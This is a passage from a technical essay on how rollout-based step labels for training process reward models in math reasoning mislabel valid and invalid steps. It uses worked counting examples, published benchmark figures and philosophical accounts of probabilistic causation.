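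The paradox can return when a grader learns from many problems at once. If the grader can't distinguish hard problems from easy ones, it will minimize its loss on soft labels by predicting 0.42 for solutions with the move and 0.72 for those without it. It will then treat the move as harmful, even if each $Q$ is correct for its own prefix. A grader that can distinguish the problems can still learn the right comparison.

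Hard labels from eight rollouts shrink the reversal but don't remove it. They average 0.954 with the move and 0.966 without it. Advantages avoid the reversal, averaging +0.024 with the move and −0.024 without it, because the labeller subtracts each problem's own success rate before the grader combines results across problems. If a move helps on every problem, its advantage is never negative, so no way of averaging can make it look harmful.

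*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar correction for a different purpose, to make labels from strong and weak completers comparable. For steps near the first one where every rollout fails, it divides the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1. In the example, this would also remove the reversal, giving average labels of 1 with the move and about 0.93 without it.

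### How often valid steps get a bad label

In these examples the hard label is usually correct, because a completer that succeeds 30 or 40% of the time will almost always succeed at least once in eight attempts. The hard label fails when success is rare even after a valid step, as it is on difficult problems.

Figures in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* allow a rough estimate of how often a valid step is labeled incorrect. Given eight attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 98.1% of GSM8K problems, 92.0% of MATH problems and 59.6% of OlympiadBench problems at least once. Suppose a solution's first line correctly restates the problem and doesn't change the chance of success. If this model generated eight rollouts from that line, all eight would fail for about 2%, 8% and 40% of the problems, respectively, and the line would get the hard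 label "incorrect". Later steps of a correct solution should usually score higher, because less can still go wrong.

Zhang and colleagues drop the steps after the first "incorrect" one, so a false label on an early step also removes later valid steps from the training data. Requiring more successful rollouts for a "correct" label makes such mistakes more common. If a labeller accepted only steps with more than four successes in eight rollouts, the valid opening with a success rate of 0.40 would be labelled "incorrect" 83% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 of the rollouts, and their grader got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend accepting a step after a single success.

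Whether these labels are mistakes depends partly on what they are called. *Math-Shepherd* trained its grader on labels that stood for "has potential" and "no potential". If eight rollouts fail after a correct restatement of an olympiad problem, "no potential" may fairly describe that completer's chances, but it would be false to call the step "incorrect".

Ding and colleagues compared hard labels with human judgements on the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, using eight rollouts per step and four different completers. They also sampled 16 complete solutions to each problem to see how often each completer solved it. Most of the errors flagged too early, including those in fully correct solutions, were on problems that the completer rarely solved. The first error was in the wrong place for 56.2% of the solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.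 These totals also include errors flagged too late or missed, so they are not rates of valid steps labeled "incorrect".

Zhao and colleagues address this by running more rollouts on problems the completer rarely solves. They use 128 per step if the completer solves the problem less than 10% of the time, and 32 if it solves it at least 90% of the time. If the success rate after a valid step is 0.02, the chance that every rollout fails is 85% with eight rollouts and 7.5% with 128.

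Graders trained on rollout labels also reject many correct solutions. The next table shows the percentage of error-free ProcessBench solutions that different graders passed. The figures for 128,000 solutions come from Xie and colleagues, and the others come from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. All the graders have about seven billion parameters.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
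|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 solutions | 91.2 | 71.9 | 41.3 | 54.4 |
| Rollouts, 128,000 solutions | 92.7 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 95.9 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| Judge model, 860,000 solutions | 99.0 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.4 |
| Human labels | 95.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 86.3 |

The first two graders rejected few correct solutions to grade-school problems but around half of the correct solutions to olympiad-level problems. The grader trained on human labels did much better on harder problems, even though its training data came only from MATH. Using hard or soft labels made little difference. In an earlier trial by Zhang and colleagues, a grader trained on hard labels passed 28.0% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, and one trained on soft labels passed 29.2%.

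The grader trained on *Math-Shepherd* data is only an apparent exception, because it passed almost everything. It found the first error in only 7.4% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions and 4.0% of those from Omni-MATH. The grader in the top row did not make up for its rejections by catching more errors. It found 12.7% of the first errors in OlympiadBench, while the grader trained on human labels found 35.7% and also passed more than twice as many correct solutions.

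These are rates for whole solutions, and one wrongly flagged step is enough to reject a solution. If a solution has ten steps and the mistakes are independent, a pass rate of 41.3% corresponds to flagging about 8.5% of valid steps. The rates also reflect both bad training labels and the grader's own mistakes, which are hard to separate.

Xie and colleagues tried to remove both kinds of label noise. They filtered out rollouts that corrected the step being labeled, then trained a grader repeatedly, each time replacing labels that differed too much from the grader's scores with those scores. They repeated the training mainly to correct bad labels on valid steps. But the share of correct solutions that passed rose only from 60.1% to 60.5% on OlympiadBench and from 54.6% to 61.9% on Omni-MATH. Most of the improvement was in catching errors, with the rate on OlympiadBench rising from 12.6% to 35.8%.

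Their example is a subtraction in base 3. Their first grader gave a score of 40.3 out of 100 to a step that converts $212_3$ to 23, and they blame the limitations of the completer. The conversion is right, although the line as printed has a 1 where the last digit should be 2. The low score probably owes more to the grader, or to the misprinted digit, than to failed rollouts from this step. The grader was trained on hard labels from eight rollouts, so if it had fitted them perfectly, a score of 0.403 would mean a success rate of only about 6%. The remaining work was to subtract 23 from 70 and convert the result back to base 3, which a mathematics model should manage far more often than that.

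## When invalid steps score high

A wrong step gets a good label if the completer often reaches the right answer after it. The completer may repair the error, or make a second error that cancels the first. The step may be a guess that happens to be right. An error can even help by prompting a check that a correct step would not have. Each of these can happen in the counting problem. The success rates are again invented, and the rate before each step is 0.60.

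### How an error can lead to 47

In earlier examples, the completer had a success rate of 0.20 after the false claim that there are 34 multiples of 3, because it sometimes recounted. Suppose another completer catches this error in 60% of rollouts and then succeeds at the same rate as from the correct count of 33, which is 0.70. Its success rate after the false claim is $0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.42$. If its success rate after the valid opening that counts the integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 is still 0.40, the false claim gets the higher soft label.

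Reasoning models have many chances to make such repairs because they write long solutions with frequent checks and false starts. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps in such solutions depend on one another. On average, a solution contained 19 checks partway through and 6 checks of a final answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original step was right 64% of the time and the replacement was right 84% of the time.

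If a solver counts 32 multiples of 3 and an overlap of 5, the two errors cancel, because $32 + 20 - 5 = 47$. A single slip can produce both errors. Suppose the solver leaves 90 off the list of multiples of 3, which gives 32 numbers. If the solver then finds the overlap by comparing this list with the multiples of 5, the overlap also lacks 90 and comes to 5. The answer is still right because 90 is on the list of multiples of 5, so the two lists together contain all 47 numbers.

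Now suppose the completer compares the lists half the time, and otherwise works out directly that 6 numbers are multiples of 15. Comparing the lists gives a false overlap of 5 and a final answer of 47, while the true overlap of 6 gives 46. With eight rollouts, the false count of 32 will almost always get the hard label "correct". The true statement that the overlap is 6 will then get the label "incorrect", so the labels place the first error on a true line.

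*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real solution that succeeds by a similar coincidence. In the problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. The problem gives the point's position after six rounds and asks where it started. A four-billion-parameter model undid the three operations in the right order but counted each one as a whole round, so it went back two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right because every two rounds return a point to where it was. A completer that continued in the same way would succeed every time, so the label would stay high however many rollouts were run.

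A solution might also open with "the answer is 47" and no working. If the completer keeps this answer, the step has a success rate of 1 and an advantage of +0.40, more than either valid opening. Models can often produce a right answer this way. Mang and colleagues had their small model give only final answers, with no reasoning, and its top 64 candidates included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On one of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

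The share was 83% for problems on which the model had jumped from invalid working to a correct result, and 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model remembered answers from its training, but note that their evidence is only correlational. Memorized answers could also raise the label of a step that isn't a guess. In one of their examples, a wrong equation gives $x = -827$, and the next line gives the correct value, 73. If a completer often did this, the wrong equation would get a high label even though no later step had corrected it.

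Finally, an obvious error can lead the completer to check its work. After the correct count of 33, our completer continues without checking and succeeds 70% of the time. Suppose that after the claim that there are 133 multiples of 3 up to 100, it identifies the mistake and recounts carefully in 95% of rollouts, and succeeds in 84% of those. The success rate is then $0.95 \times 0.84 \approx 0.80$, which gives the false claim an advantage of +0.20, twice that of the correct count.

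There is evidence that models are more likely to check a step when it is wrong. In the solutions that Lee and colleagues studied, 78.1% of the steps that a model commented on favorably were correct, compared with 45.6% of those it commented on negatively. But this doesn't show that an error ever leads to a higher success rate than the correct step would have. A labeler could test that by running rollouts from both steps.

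| Step | How the rollouts succeed | $Q$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 34 multiples of 3 | The completer corrects the count | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| There are 32 multiples of 3 (90 is missing) | A second error cancels the first | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| The answer is 47 (no working) | The completer keeps the guess | 1 | +0.40 |
| There are 133 multiples of 3 | The completer recounts carefully | 0.80 | +0.20 |

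With eight rollouts, each of these steps gets the hard label "correct" at least 98% of the time. The first two have negative advantages, but the valid opening that counts the integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 has an even lower advantage of −0.20.

These cases count to different degrees against Feng and colleagues' axiom that any incorrect step makes the final answer incorrect. The corrected counts of 34 and 133 contradict it only if a retracted line is still part of the solution. Some researchers exclude such lines. *InT* (2026) prompts a model to find the first "critical error" in a solution, excluding any error that a later step corrects or disputes. Mang and colleagues likewise tell their judge model to ignore errors that the solution itself corrects.

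The cancelling errors contradict the axiom under either convention, because both false lines remain in the final argument. The guessed answer, 47, follows from the problem, so it contradicts the axiom only if a correct step also needs support from the written working.

### The second gunman

The claim that there are 133 multiples of 3 raises the chance of success and helps bring it about. An event can also raise the chance of an outcome without helping to bring it about. Hitchcock thinks philosophers have largely ignored such cases.

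In his main example, two gunmen fire at a vase. Each has a 50% chance of hitting it, independently of the other, so the vase shatters with probability $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. The first gunman hits the vase and the second misses. The second shot raised the probability of shattering from 0.50 to 0.75, and the vase did shatter, but the second shot didn't cause it.

A solution can have the same structure, though Hitchcock does not make this comparison. Suppose it begins with an unsupported but correct guess of 47, and the completer then counts from scratch. Half the time the completer finishes the count and gets 47. Otherwise it gets stuck, and half of those times it falls back on the guess. The success rate is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ with the guess and 0.50 without it. But the count produced the answer in two thirds of the successful rollouts, and in those the guess contributed nothing,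 like the bullet that missed.

The soft label of 0.75 still accurately reflects the guess's tendency to help this completer, but it doesn't show that the guess contributed to any particular success.

David Lewis and Paul Humphreys defend probability-raising against cases like this. Humphreys discusses a mouse that develops a tumor after exposure to two carcinogens, each of which raises the risk. On his view, both chemicals contribute to the chance of a tumor, and after that "nothing else causal happens". Hitchcock describes the chemicals as adding to a *probability pool*. Whether the tumor appears is pure chance, so there is no further fact about which chemical was responsible, and both count as causes. Lewis similarly denies that there must be a definite answer to whether the effect would have occurred without one of its causes.

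Hitchcock accepts that some cases work this way. Suppose Gene and Pat pull on a rope together, and it breaks. Either alone would have had a 50% chance of breaking it, and together they had a 75% chance. It would be misguided to ask whose pull really broke it. With the gunmen, however, something else causal happens after the shots, because one bullet hits the vase and the other doesn't.

The rope and the vase involve the same probabilities, so no calculation from those probabilities can tell them apart. For the same reason, we can't tell from $Q$ or $A$ whether a completer combined the guess with its count or ignored it. A language model may be more like the rope than its written solution suggests. It computes the probability of each new piece of text from all the text before it, so an early guess of 47 could make "47" more likely at the end of a count that never mentions the guess.

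A more natural reply is to trace the process that led to the effect. A bullet traveled from the first gun to the vase, and nothing similar connects the second gunman to the shattering. In the solution, we could trace 47 back to the counts of 33, 20 and 6 and find no link to the guess.

Hitchcock has two doubts about this reply. First, light and sound also travel from the second gunman to the vase, so the theory has to say which processes count. It could require a process that carries enough energy to shatter the vase, but defining "enough" would almost certainly bring back probabilities or claims about what would otherwise have happened. Second, some causes have no such process. If a secret service agent jumps in front of a bullet, she causes the target to survive, although nothing relevant passes from her to the target.

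Reasoning steps can prevent errors in the same way. For example, a note that 0 is outside the range from 1 to 100 could stop the completer from counting 0 as a multiple of 3 and getting 34. If no later line refers to the note, tracing the working would give it no credit.

Hitchcock also considers describing the effect more precisely. The second shot raised the chance that the vase would shatter, but perhaps not the chance that it would shatter exactly as it did. This works for our guess, which raises the chance of a right answer but leaves the chance of getting 47 from a completed count at 0.50. Another option is to compare probabilities just before the effect, when the second bullet is already flying wide and can no longer make a difference.

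Hitchcock finds neither fully convincing, because both depend on details we don't need to know to judge the case. The second shot might have slightly changed how the vase broke, or kept some small chance of hitting until the last moment. Similarly, a guess near the top of a solution could slightly affect every later line. Hitchcock concludes that probabilistic theories of actual causes need more work, not that they must fail.

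### Discarding rollouts that revise the step

Xie and colleagues correct labels by having a judge model count a success as a failure if the rollout succeeded by revising the step. Like the process reply, this method examines how each rollout reached the right answer. In our example, every rollout that succeeded after the claim that there are 34 multiples of 3 did so by correcting the count. A perfect judge would therefore count all of these successes as failures, and the label would become "incorrect".

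With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both completer and judge, the correction raised the labels' F1 against PRM800K's human labels from 0.521 to 0.685 and their accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. The correction can only change "correct" labels to "incorrect", so the rise in accuracy means it fixed the labels of at least 7 wrong steps per 100 steps on average. The gains were smaller with some other completers.

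Xie and colleagues then trained graders with seven billion parameters on labels from another completer and tested them on ProcessBench. The table shows how often each grader found the first error in a flawed solution, along with its average F1.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels from eight rollouts | 33.2% | 21.5% | 12.6% | 12.9% | 30.4 |
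| After discarding rollouts that revise the step | 55.6% | 41.9% | 22.5% | 20.8% | 44.3 |
| With iterative relabeling as well | 65.5% | 55.2% | 35.8% | 32.9% | 57.4 |

Discarding the revising rollouts helped the grader find many more errors. The share of error-free solutions that passed also rose by about one or two percentage points on every problem set, so the improvement didn't come from rejecting more solutions overall. Xie and colleagues report an average F1 of 44.3 for the second grader, but recomputing it from the accuracies they list gives about 47, so the benefit may be larger than reported.

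The iterative relabeling replaced some labels with the grader's own scores, without new rollouts or judgments. It could help only because the grader had learned patterns from the rest of the data that contradicted some individual labels.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although $481 = 13 \times 37$. The grader trained on the original labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the corrections lowered the score to 42.6 and then 35.8. If a grader fitted its hard labels perfectly, a score of 88.9 would mean the completer recovered from the error in only about one rollout in four.

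It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from tracing the route to the answer, because the prompt also asks the judge whether the step itself is correct. A judge that looked only for revisions would keep the successes after the list without 90, because those rollouts never correct the list. It would also keep the rollouts that count from scratch after a guess of 47, since they ignore the guess without rejecting it. The correction therefore handles rollouts that repair an invalid step, but not the case that most resembles the second gunman.

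The correction also differs from the process reply when an error prompts a useful check. The false claim that there are 133 multiples of 3 causes the careful recount, so tracing the causes of success would give the error some credit. The correction discards these rollouts because they revise the claim. That makes sense for Xie and colleagues, who want labels that measure validity.

### How often right answers contain wrong steps

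*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that, in hand checks, 5.1% of solutions with right answers on GSM8K had flawed reasoning, compared with 43.4% on Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues point out that running more rollouts per step makes the estimates of success probability less variable but doesn't eliminate such solutions.

The share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning can rise with difficulty even if flawed reasoning succeeds no more often. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 3 attempts out of 100 on every problem. On a problem where it also succeeds by sound reasoning in 57 attempts, 5% of its right answers come from flawed reasoning. On a harder problem where sound reasoning succeeds in only 4 attempts, the share is 43%.

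Those solutions came from a small model, but larger and newer ones also produce right answers with flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model had flawed reasoning, and gave them to stronger models from 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because they chose questions that had already produced flawed reasoning, these rates, from 14% to 48%, are a poor guide to how often it occurs on ordinary problems.

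Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied newer models on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, giving 237 solutions. Of the 154 with right answers, 24 contained an error, or about 16%. The researchers sorted these by the role that the error played:

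| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| The solution repaired it, or made it while exploring an approach | 8 |
| It concerned a side claim | 7 |
| It was numerical or algebraic and did not change the answer | 7 |
| It left the answer without a valid argument | 2 |

In one of the last two, the question was how many of a system's eigenvalues lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

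The rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Leaving out the 8 repaired or exploratory errors would lower it from 16% to 10%, and counting only the 2 solutions without a valid argument would lower it to 1%. Unlike Yeadon and colleagues, Mang and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error. The most common flaw in their small model's solutions was failing to check a condition, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. The physics labels are also uncertain. Human and AI annotations agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions.

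These rates are the share of right answers that come with an error, but a rollout label depends on how often a model reaches the right answer after making an error. The physics solutions allow a rough estimate of this too, because whatever a model writes after its first error is in effect one rollout from that error, with the same model as the completer. All 83 solutions with wrong answers contained an error, as did 24 with right answers, so the average success rate after a first error was about 22% (24 of 107).

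If every first error had this success rate, hard labels from eight rollouts would mark 87% of these errors "correct". The true figure is probably lower, because some errors almost never lead to a right answer and others often do.

In long solutions, many errors have no effect on the answer. Lee and colleagues traced the wrong steps of three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-oss-120B. Language models judged the steps and marked which later steps used them. The researchers found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 14.4% contributed to a wrong answer and 6.0% to a right one.

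If a completer drops a wrong step and starts again, its success rate is about the same as if the step had never been written. The advantage is then close to zero, and the soft label mostly reflects how hard the problem is for that completer. On an easy problem, an abandoned error gets a high soft label, and Xie and colleagues' correction lowers that label only if the rollouts explicitly reject the step.

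## Whether more samples or other policies close the gap

Rollouts can mislabel a step for two reasons. Chance can make the observed share of successes differ from the completer's true success rate, and the true success rate can itself be a poor guide to validity. More rollouts reduce only the error that comes from chance.

### More rollouts

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that a soft label from $N$ rollouts equals the completer's success rate $Q$ on average, with variance $Q(1-Q)/N$. They also prove that no unbiased estimate from the same $N$ results has a lower variance. They conclude that the error in rollout labels comes mainly from variance, not bias.

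That conclusion holds if the label should report the completer's success rate. If it should report validity, let $v$ be 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. The average squared error of the soft label is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac{K}{N} - v\right)^2\right] = \frac{Q(1-Q)}{N} + (Q-v)^2$$

Only the first term shrinks as $N$ grows. For example, the completer in the counting problem succeeds 40% of the time after the valid opening and 42% of the time after the false claim that there are 34 multiples of 3.

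| Step | Error with 8 rollouts | With 128 | With unlimited rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the integers divisible by neither (valid) | 0.390 | 0.362 | 0.360 |
| There are 34 multiples of 3 (invalid) | 0.207 | 0.178 | 0.176 |

More rollouts can even make a comparison between a valid and an invalid step less accurate. With eight rollouts from each step, the valid one gets the higher soft label about 37% of the time, but with 10,000 from each, this falls to about 0.2%.

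Hard labels, which mark a step "correct" if at least one rollout succeeds, have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues use 128 rollouts per step on the hardest problems. With that many, most valid steps with a success rate of 0.02 are labeled "correct", but so are more errors. If the success rate after an error is 0.01, going from 8 rollouts to 128 raises the error's chance of being labeled "correct" from 8% to 72%. The gap between the two kinds of step is widest at about 69 rollouts, when the valid step has a 75% chance of that label and the error has a 50% chance. Zhao and colleagues did find many wrong steps among those with at least one success. They also had a judge model label the steps, and they discarded every solution in which the two sets of labels differed on any step, which removed about 51% of the data.

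Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, found signs of the same problem in a dataset of reasoning about images, which had hard labels from 16 rollouts per step. They trained graders on two subsets, each a quarter of the data, with similar shares of steps labeled "incorrect". The subset with the higher average success rate, 0.72 against 0.60, produced the better grader. They attribute the difference to wrong labels, arguing that many steps labeled "correct" after only a few successes are errors that a later step happened to correct.

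### Getting more from each rollout

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so some researchers try to reduce sampling error without running more of them. Sun and colleagues reuse the rollouts from the next step. A step's success rate is an average over the possible next steps, so rollouts from a sampled next step also estimate it without bias.

In the original counting example, the success rate at the start is 0.60, and eight rollouts from there estimate it with a variance of 0.030. Eight rollouts that begin after a sampled opening have a variance of 0.0475, because the result also depends on which opening the completer chose. A weighted average of the two, with 61% of the weight on the rollouts from the start, has a variance of 0.018, which is as good as 13 rollouts from the start. The best weights depend on success rates that the labeler doesn't know, so Sun and colleagues estimate those rates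 with the grader they are training. In their simulation, the method made eight rollouts about as accurate as ten.

The method raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.8% when a grader built on DeepSeekMath-7B chose among 32 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, but accuracy stayed at 29.0% with a grader built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Sun and colleagues tested how well the graders chose answers and guided search, but not how well they found wrong steps.

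In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li and colleagues tested both. Ordinary training treats 5 successes in 16 rollouts as if the success rate were exactly 5/16. Their grader instead predicts a distribution over possible success rates, described by its mean and how tightly it clusters around that mean. Training rewards the grader for making the observed count likely, so it penalizes a tight distribution around the wrong value more than a loose one.

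When the grader chose among 16 solutions, its average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than an ordinary grader's, depending on the base model. Some of this gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps. But the F1 for classifying individual steps as right or wrong changed by only −0.6 to +1.2 points, as expected from a method that addresses only sampling error. The predicted reliability applies to the estimate of the success rate, so an error that the completer nearly always repairs can get a high score with high confidence.

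### Stronger and weaker completers

Another approach is to change the completer. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completers with PRM800K's human labels, and the two sets still disagreed even with more capable completers or more rollouts. All seven completers came from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical, 1.5 billion parameters | 65.5% | 0.698 |
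| Same, tuned to follow instructions | 66.5% | 0.650 |
| Mathematical, 7 billion | 64.6% | 0.674 |
| Same, tuned to follow instructions | 66.5% | 0.671 |
| General, 7 billion | 61.0% | 0.521 |
| General, 14 billion | 61.0% | 0.551 |
| General, 32 billion | 63.1% | 0.549 |

The smallest mathematical model has a much higher F1 than the largest general one, 0.698 against 0.549, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The mathematical models also have a higher F1 than the general one at seven billion parameters, and among the general models F1 barely changes between 14 and 32 billion.

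Those two models differ in accuracy by only 2.4 points. The F1 scores seem to measure how well the labels pick out *wrong* steps. Xie and colleagues' correction for rollouts that revise a step can only remove "correct" labels, and it could not have raised F1 as much as it did if F1 were measured on correct steps. If so, F1 and accuracy together imply that the small model's labels rightly flag about 40 wrong steps in every 100 steps, while the 32-billion-parameter model's flag about 22. But the small model also wrongly flags about 15 more valid steps per 100, so most of its lead in F1 comes from labeling more steps "incorrect". The figures also imply that between 45% and 59% of the test steps were wrong, so a rule that flagged every step would have an F1 between 0.62 and 0.74.

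A stronger completer succeeds more often than a weaker one after both valid and invalid steps. In an example from *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as $13 \times 10$. A weak completer continues from there and answers 529/4. A strong one notices that the squares would not be whole numbers, finds the factors 19 and 7, and correctly answers 205. The false factorization gets a better label from the strong completer because that completer is better at mathematics.

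If a completer succeeds after every step, or after none, its labels cannot distinguish valid steps from invalid ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability should match the problem's difficulty.

### Correcting for the completer's ability

Their method, *SCAN*, measures this match by how often the completer solves the whole problem, which they call its *self-confidence*. Completers placed errors too early mainly when self-confidence was low. Late placements by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct were concentrated on problems it usually solved, where it could repair mistakes, while late placements by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were more evenly distributed. On problems the completers usually solved, they tended to place the error slightly too late, and large misses were rarer than small ones.

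SCAN therefore keeps only problems on which the completer has high self-confidence. It treats solutions with correct answers as error-free and runs no rollouts from their steps. For the other solutions, it runs eight rollouts from each step in turn, stopping at the first step where all eight fail. The true first error may lie just before that step, so SCAN gives the two preceding steps soft labels divided by self-confidence. Earlier steps keep their hard labels.

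On ProcessBench, SCAN reduced the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% with the Llama model as completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with the Qwen model. The method drops problems that are hard for the completer, so these figures don't show that it labels those problems better.

Ding and colleagues trained a grader on 101,000 solutions labeled by a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters. Its average F1 was 56.8, about the same as the 56.5 of a grader trained on PRM800K's human labels. Adding 97,000 solutions labeled by two other completers raised it to 59.1. Despite the similar averages, the grader trained on the larger dataset passed only 47.8% of error-free solutions on OlympiadBench, compared with 87.3% for the one trained on human labels. It found more of the first errors there, 44.2% compared with 35.7%.

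The correction adjusts for how well a completer does on a problem overall, but not for which steps it handles badly or which errors it repairs. In the counting problem, with a self-confidence of 0.60, the valid opening's soft label rises from 0.40 to 0.67 and the false claim's from 0.42 to 0.70, so the false claim still scores higher. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that rollouts can't remove errors from solutions that reach the right answer, and SCAN accepts such solutions without checking their steps.

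### Every completer, or an average of them

If the problem is that each completer has its own strengths, a labeler could use several, but would then have to choose how to combine their results. Philosophers have faced a similar choice about how to combine different circumstances. Under Cartwright's test, known as *contextual unanimity*, a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context.

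Dupré's imaginary gene, which makes smoking protective for a few people, is enough to make smoking fail that test. His weighted average over contexts amounts to asking whether the cause raises the probability of the effect in a *fair sample*, one that represents the whole population. If $B$ ranges over the background contexts, the condition is

$$\sum_B P(E \mid C \,\&\, B)\,P(B) > \sum_B P(E \mid \neg C \,\&\, B)\,P(B)$$

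Eells kept the demand for unanimity but made causal claims relative to a population. Smoking would be a *mixed cause* of cancer among people in general, but a positive cause among those without the gene and a negative cause among those with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Dupré and Eells disagree mainly about how to use the word "cause", since they can agree on all the probabilities.

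These philosophers' accounts can be extended to language models by treating each completer as a background context. A completer counts as one because it affects the chance of a right answer and the step doesn't cause the labeler to choose that completer. Contextual unanimity then requires every completer to be more likely to reach a right answer after the step than after the alternatives, whereas Dupré's rule compares averages over the completers.

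Now suppose a solution to the counting problem states that the number of integers from 1 to 100 divisible by neither 3 nor 5 is

$$\sum_{d \mid 15} \mu(d)\left\lfloor \frac{100}{d} \right\rfloor$$

Here $\mu$ is the Möbius function from number theory, which is 1, −1, −1 and 1 for the divisors 1, 3, 5 and 15. The step is valid, and the sum is $100 - 33 - 20 + 6 = 53$. A strong completer can use the formula, but a weak one has no idea what to do with it. With invented success rates:

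| Completer | After the formula | After another step |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Weak | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Equal average | 0.485 | 0.70 |

The formula fails under unanimity because the weak completer does worse after it. It also fails under an equal average, and would pass only if strong completers made up more than about 91% of the sample. For Dupré's smokers, the weights come from a real population, in which a definite share of people have the gene. Completers have no such natural population, so a labeler could change the result by adding more weak models. Eells's approach accurately describes the formula as helping strong completers and harming weak ones, but this describes only its usefulness.

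Unanimity can also accept a false step. The claim that there are 133 multiples of 3 might raise every completer's success rate by prompting a careful recount. A more lenient rule, which accepts a step if any completer can succeed after it, would accept the formula but also every error that the strongest completer can repair.

### Keeping only the labels that completers share

Wang and colleagues use two completers differently. They run eight rollouts per step from a weak model and eight from a strong one, and keep the step only if both models give it the same hard label. A step can be kept without improving either model's chance of success.

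This might work if the strong completer can succeed wherever the weak one does. When both label a step correct, even the weak completer has succeeded, and the weak completer repairs few errors. When both label it incorrect, even the strong completer has failed, which seldom happens after a valid step. In the example with the two squares, the models disagree about the false factorization, so the filter removes it.

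Wang and colleagues checked the labels on 50 problems from PRM800K, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the weak completer and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the strong one. The weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong completer's were 83.4% accurate. The labels that passed the filter were 94.1% accurate.

The last figure covers only the steps on which the two models agreed. Whenever two hard labels differ, exactly one is right, so the three accuracies imply that, of all steps, the models agreed on about 70% and were both wrong on about 4.1%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on $0.218 \times 0.166$, or 3.6%. The models made largely different mistakes in this small test, which is why their agreement was good evidence that a label was correct.

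The effect on training was smaller. Wang and colleagues trained graders for problems with images and had them choose among eight solutions. On the benchmark MathVista, a grader trained on 5,000 filtered solutions reached 74.1%, against 73.1% for one trained on 5,000 random solutions. With further improvements to training, the filtered set reached 75.2%. A set of 300,000 solutions with ordinary rollout labels reached 75.5%, but producing its labels took about 45 times as much computing time. Most of that difference seems to come from needing less data, since the random 5,000 did nearly as well as the filtered 5,000. Li and colleagues likewise found that a grader trained on a random quarter of their much larger dataset was almost as good as one trained on all of it.

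*DC-W2S* (2026) applies a related filter to biological reasoning, based on agreement about each step and about similar steps. Training on the most reliable group, about 62% of the labels, gave an F1 of about 64%, slightly below the result from training on all the labels. Adding steps that were ambiguous on their own but resembled reliable ones improved results on unfamiliar kinds of problems, so discarding every uncertain step can remove useful examples.

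Such a filter would usually drop the Möbius formula step. The strong completer would almost always label it "correct", but there is an 85% chance that all eight of the weak completer's rollouts would fail. The filter would also tend to drop errors that only the strong completer can repair. A grader trained on the remaining steps would get few examples of difficult valid reasoning or subtle errors.

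Checking for agreement also misses mistakes that both completers make. For example, both models might follow the false count of 32 multiples of 3 with the second error that cancels it, and the count would get two "correct" labels. Models trained on similar data may also have memorized the same answers or have trouble with the same notation. The method works only while one completer remains weak, because if both can repair an error, both will label the faulty step correct.

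## What a step contributed to one particular solution

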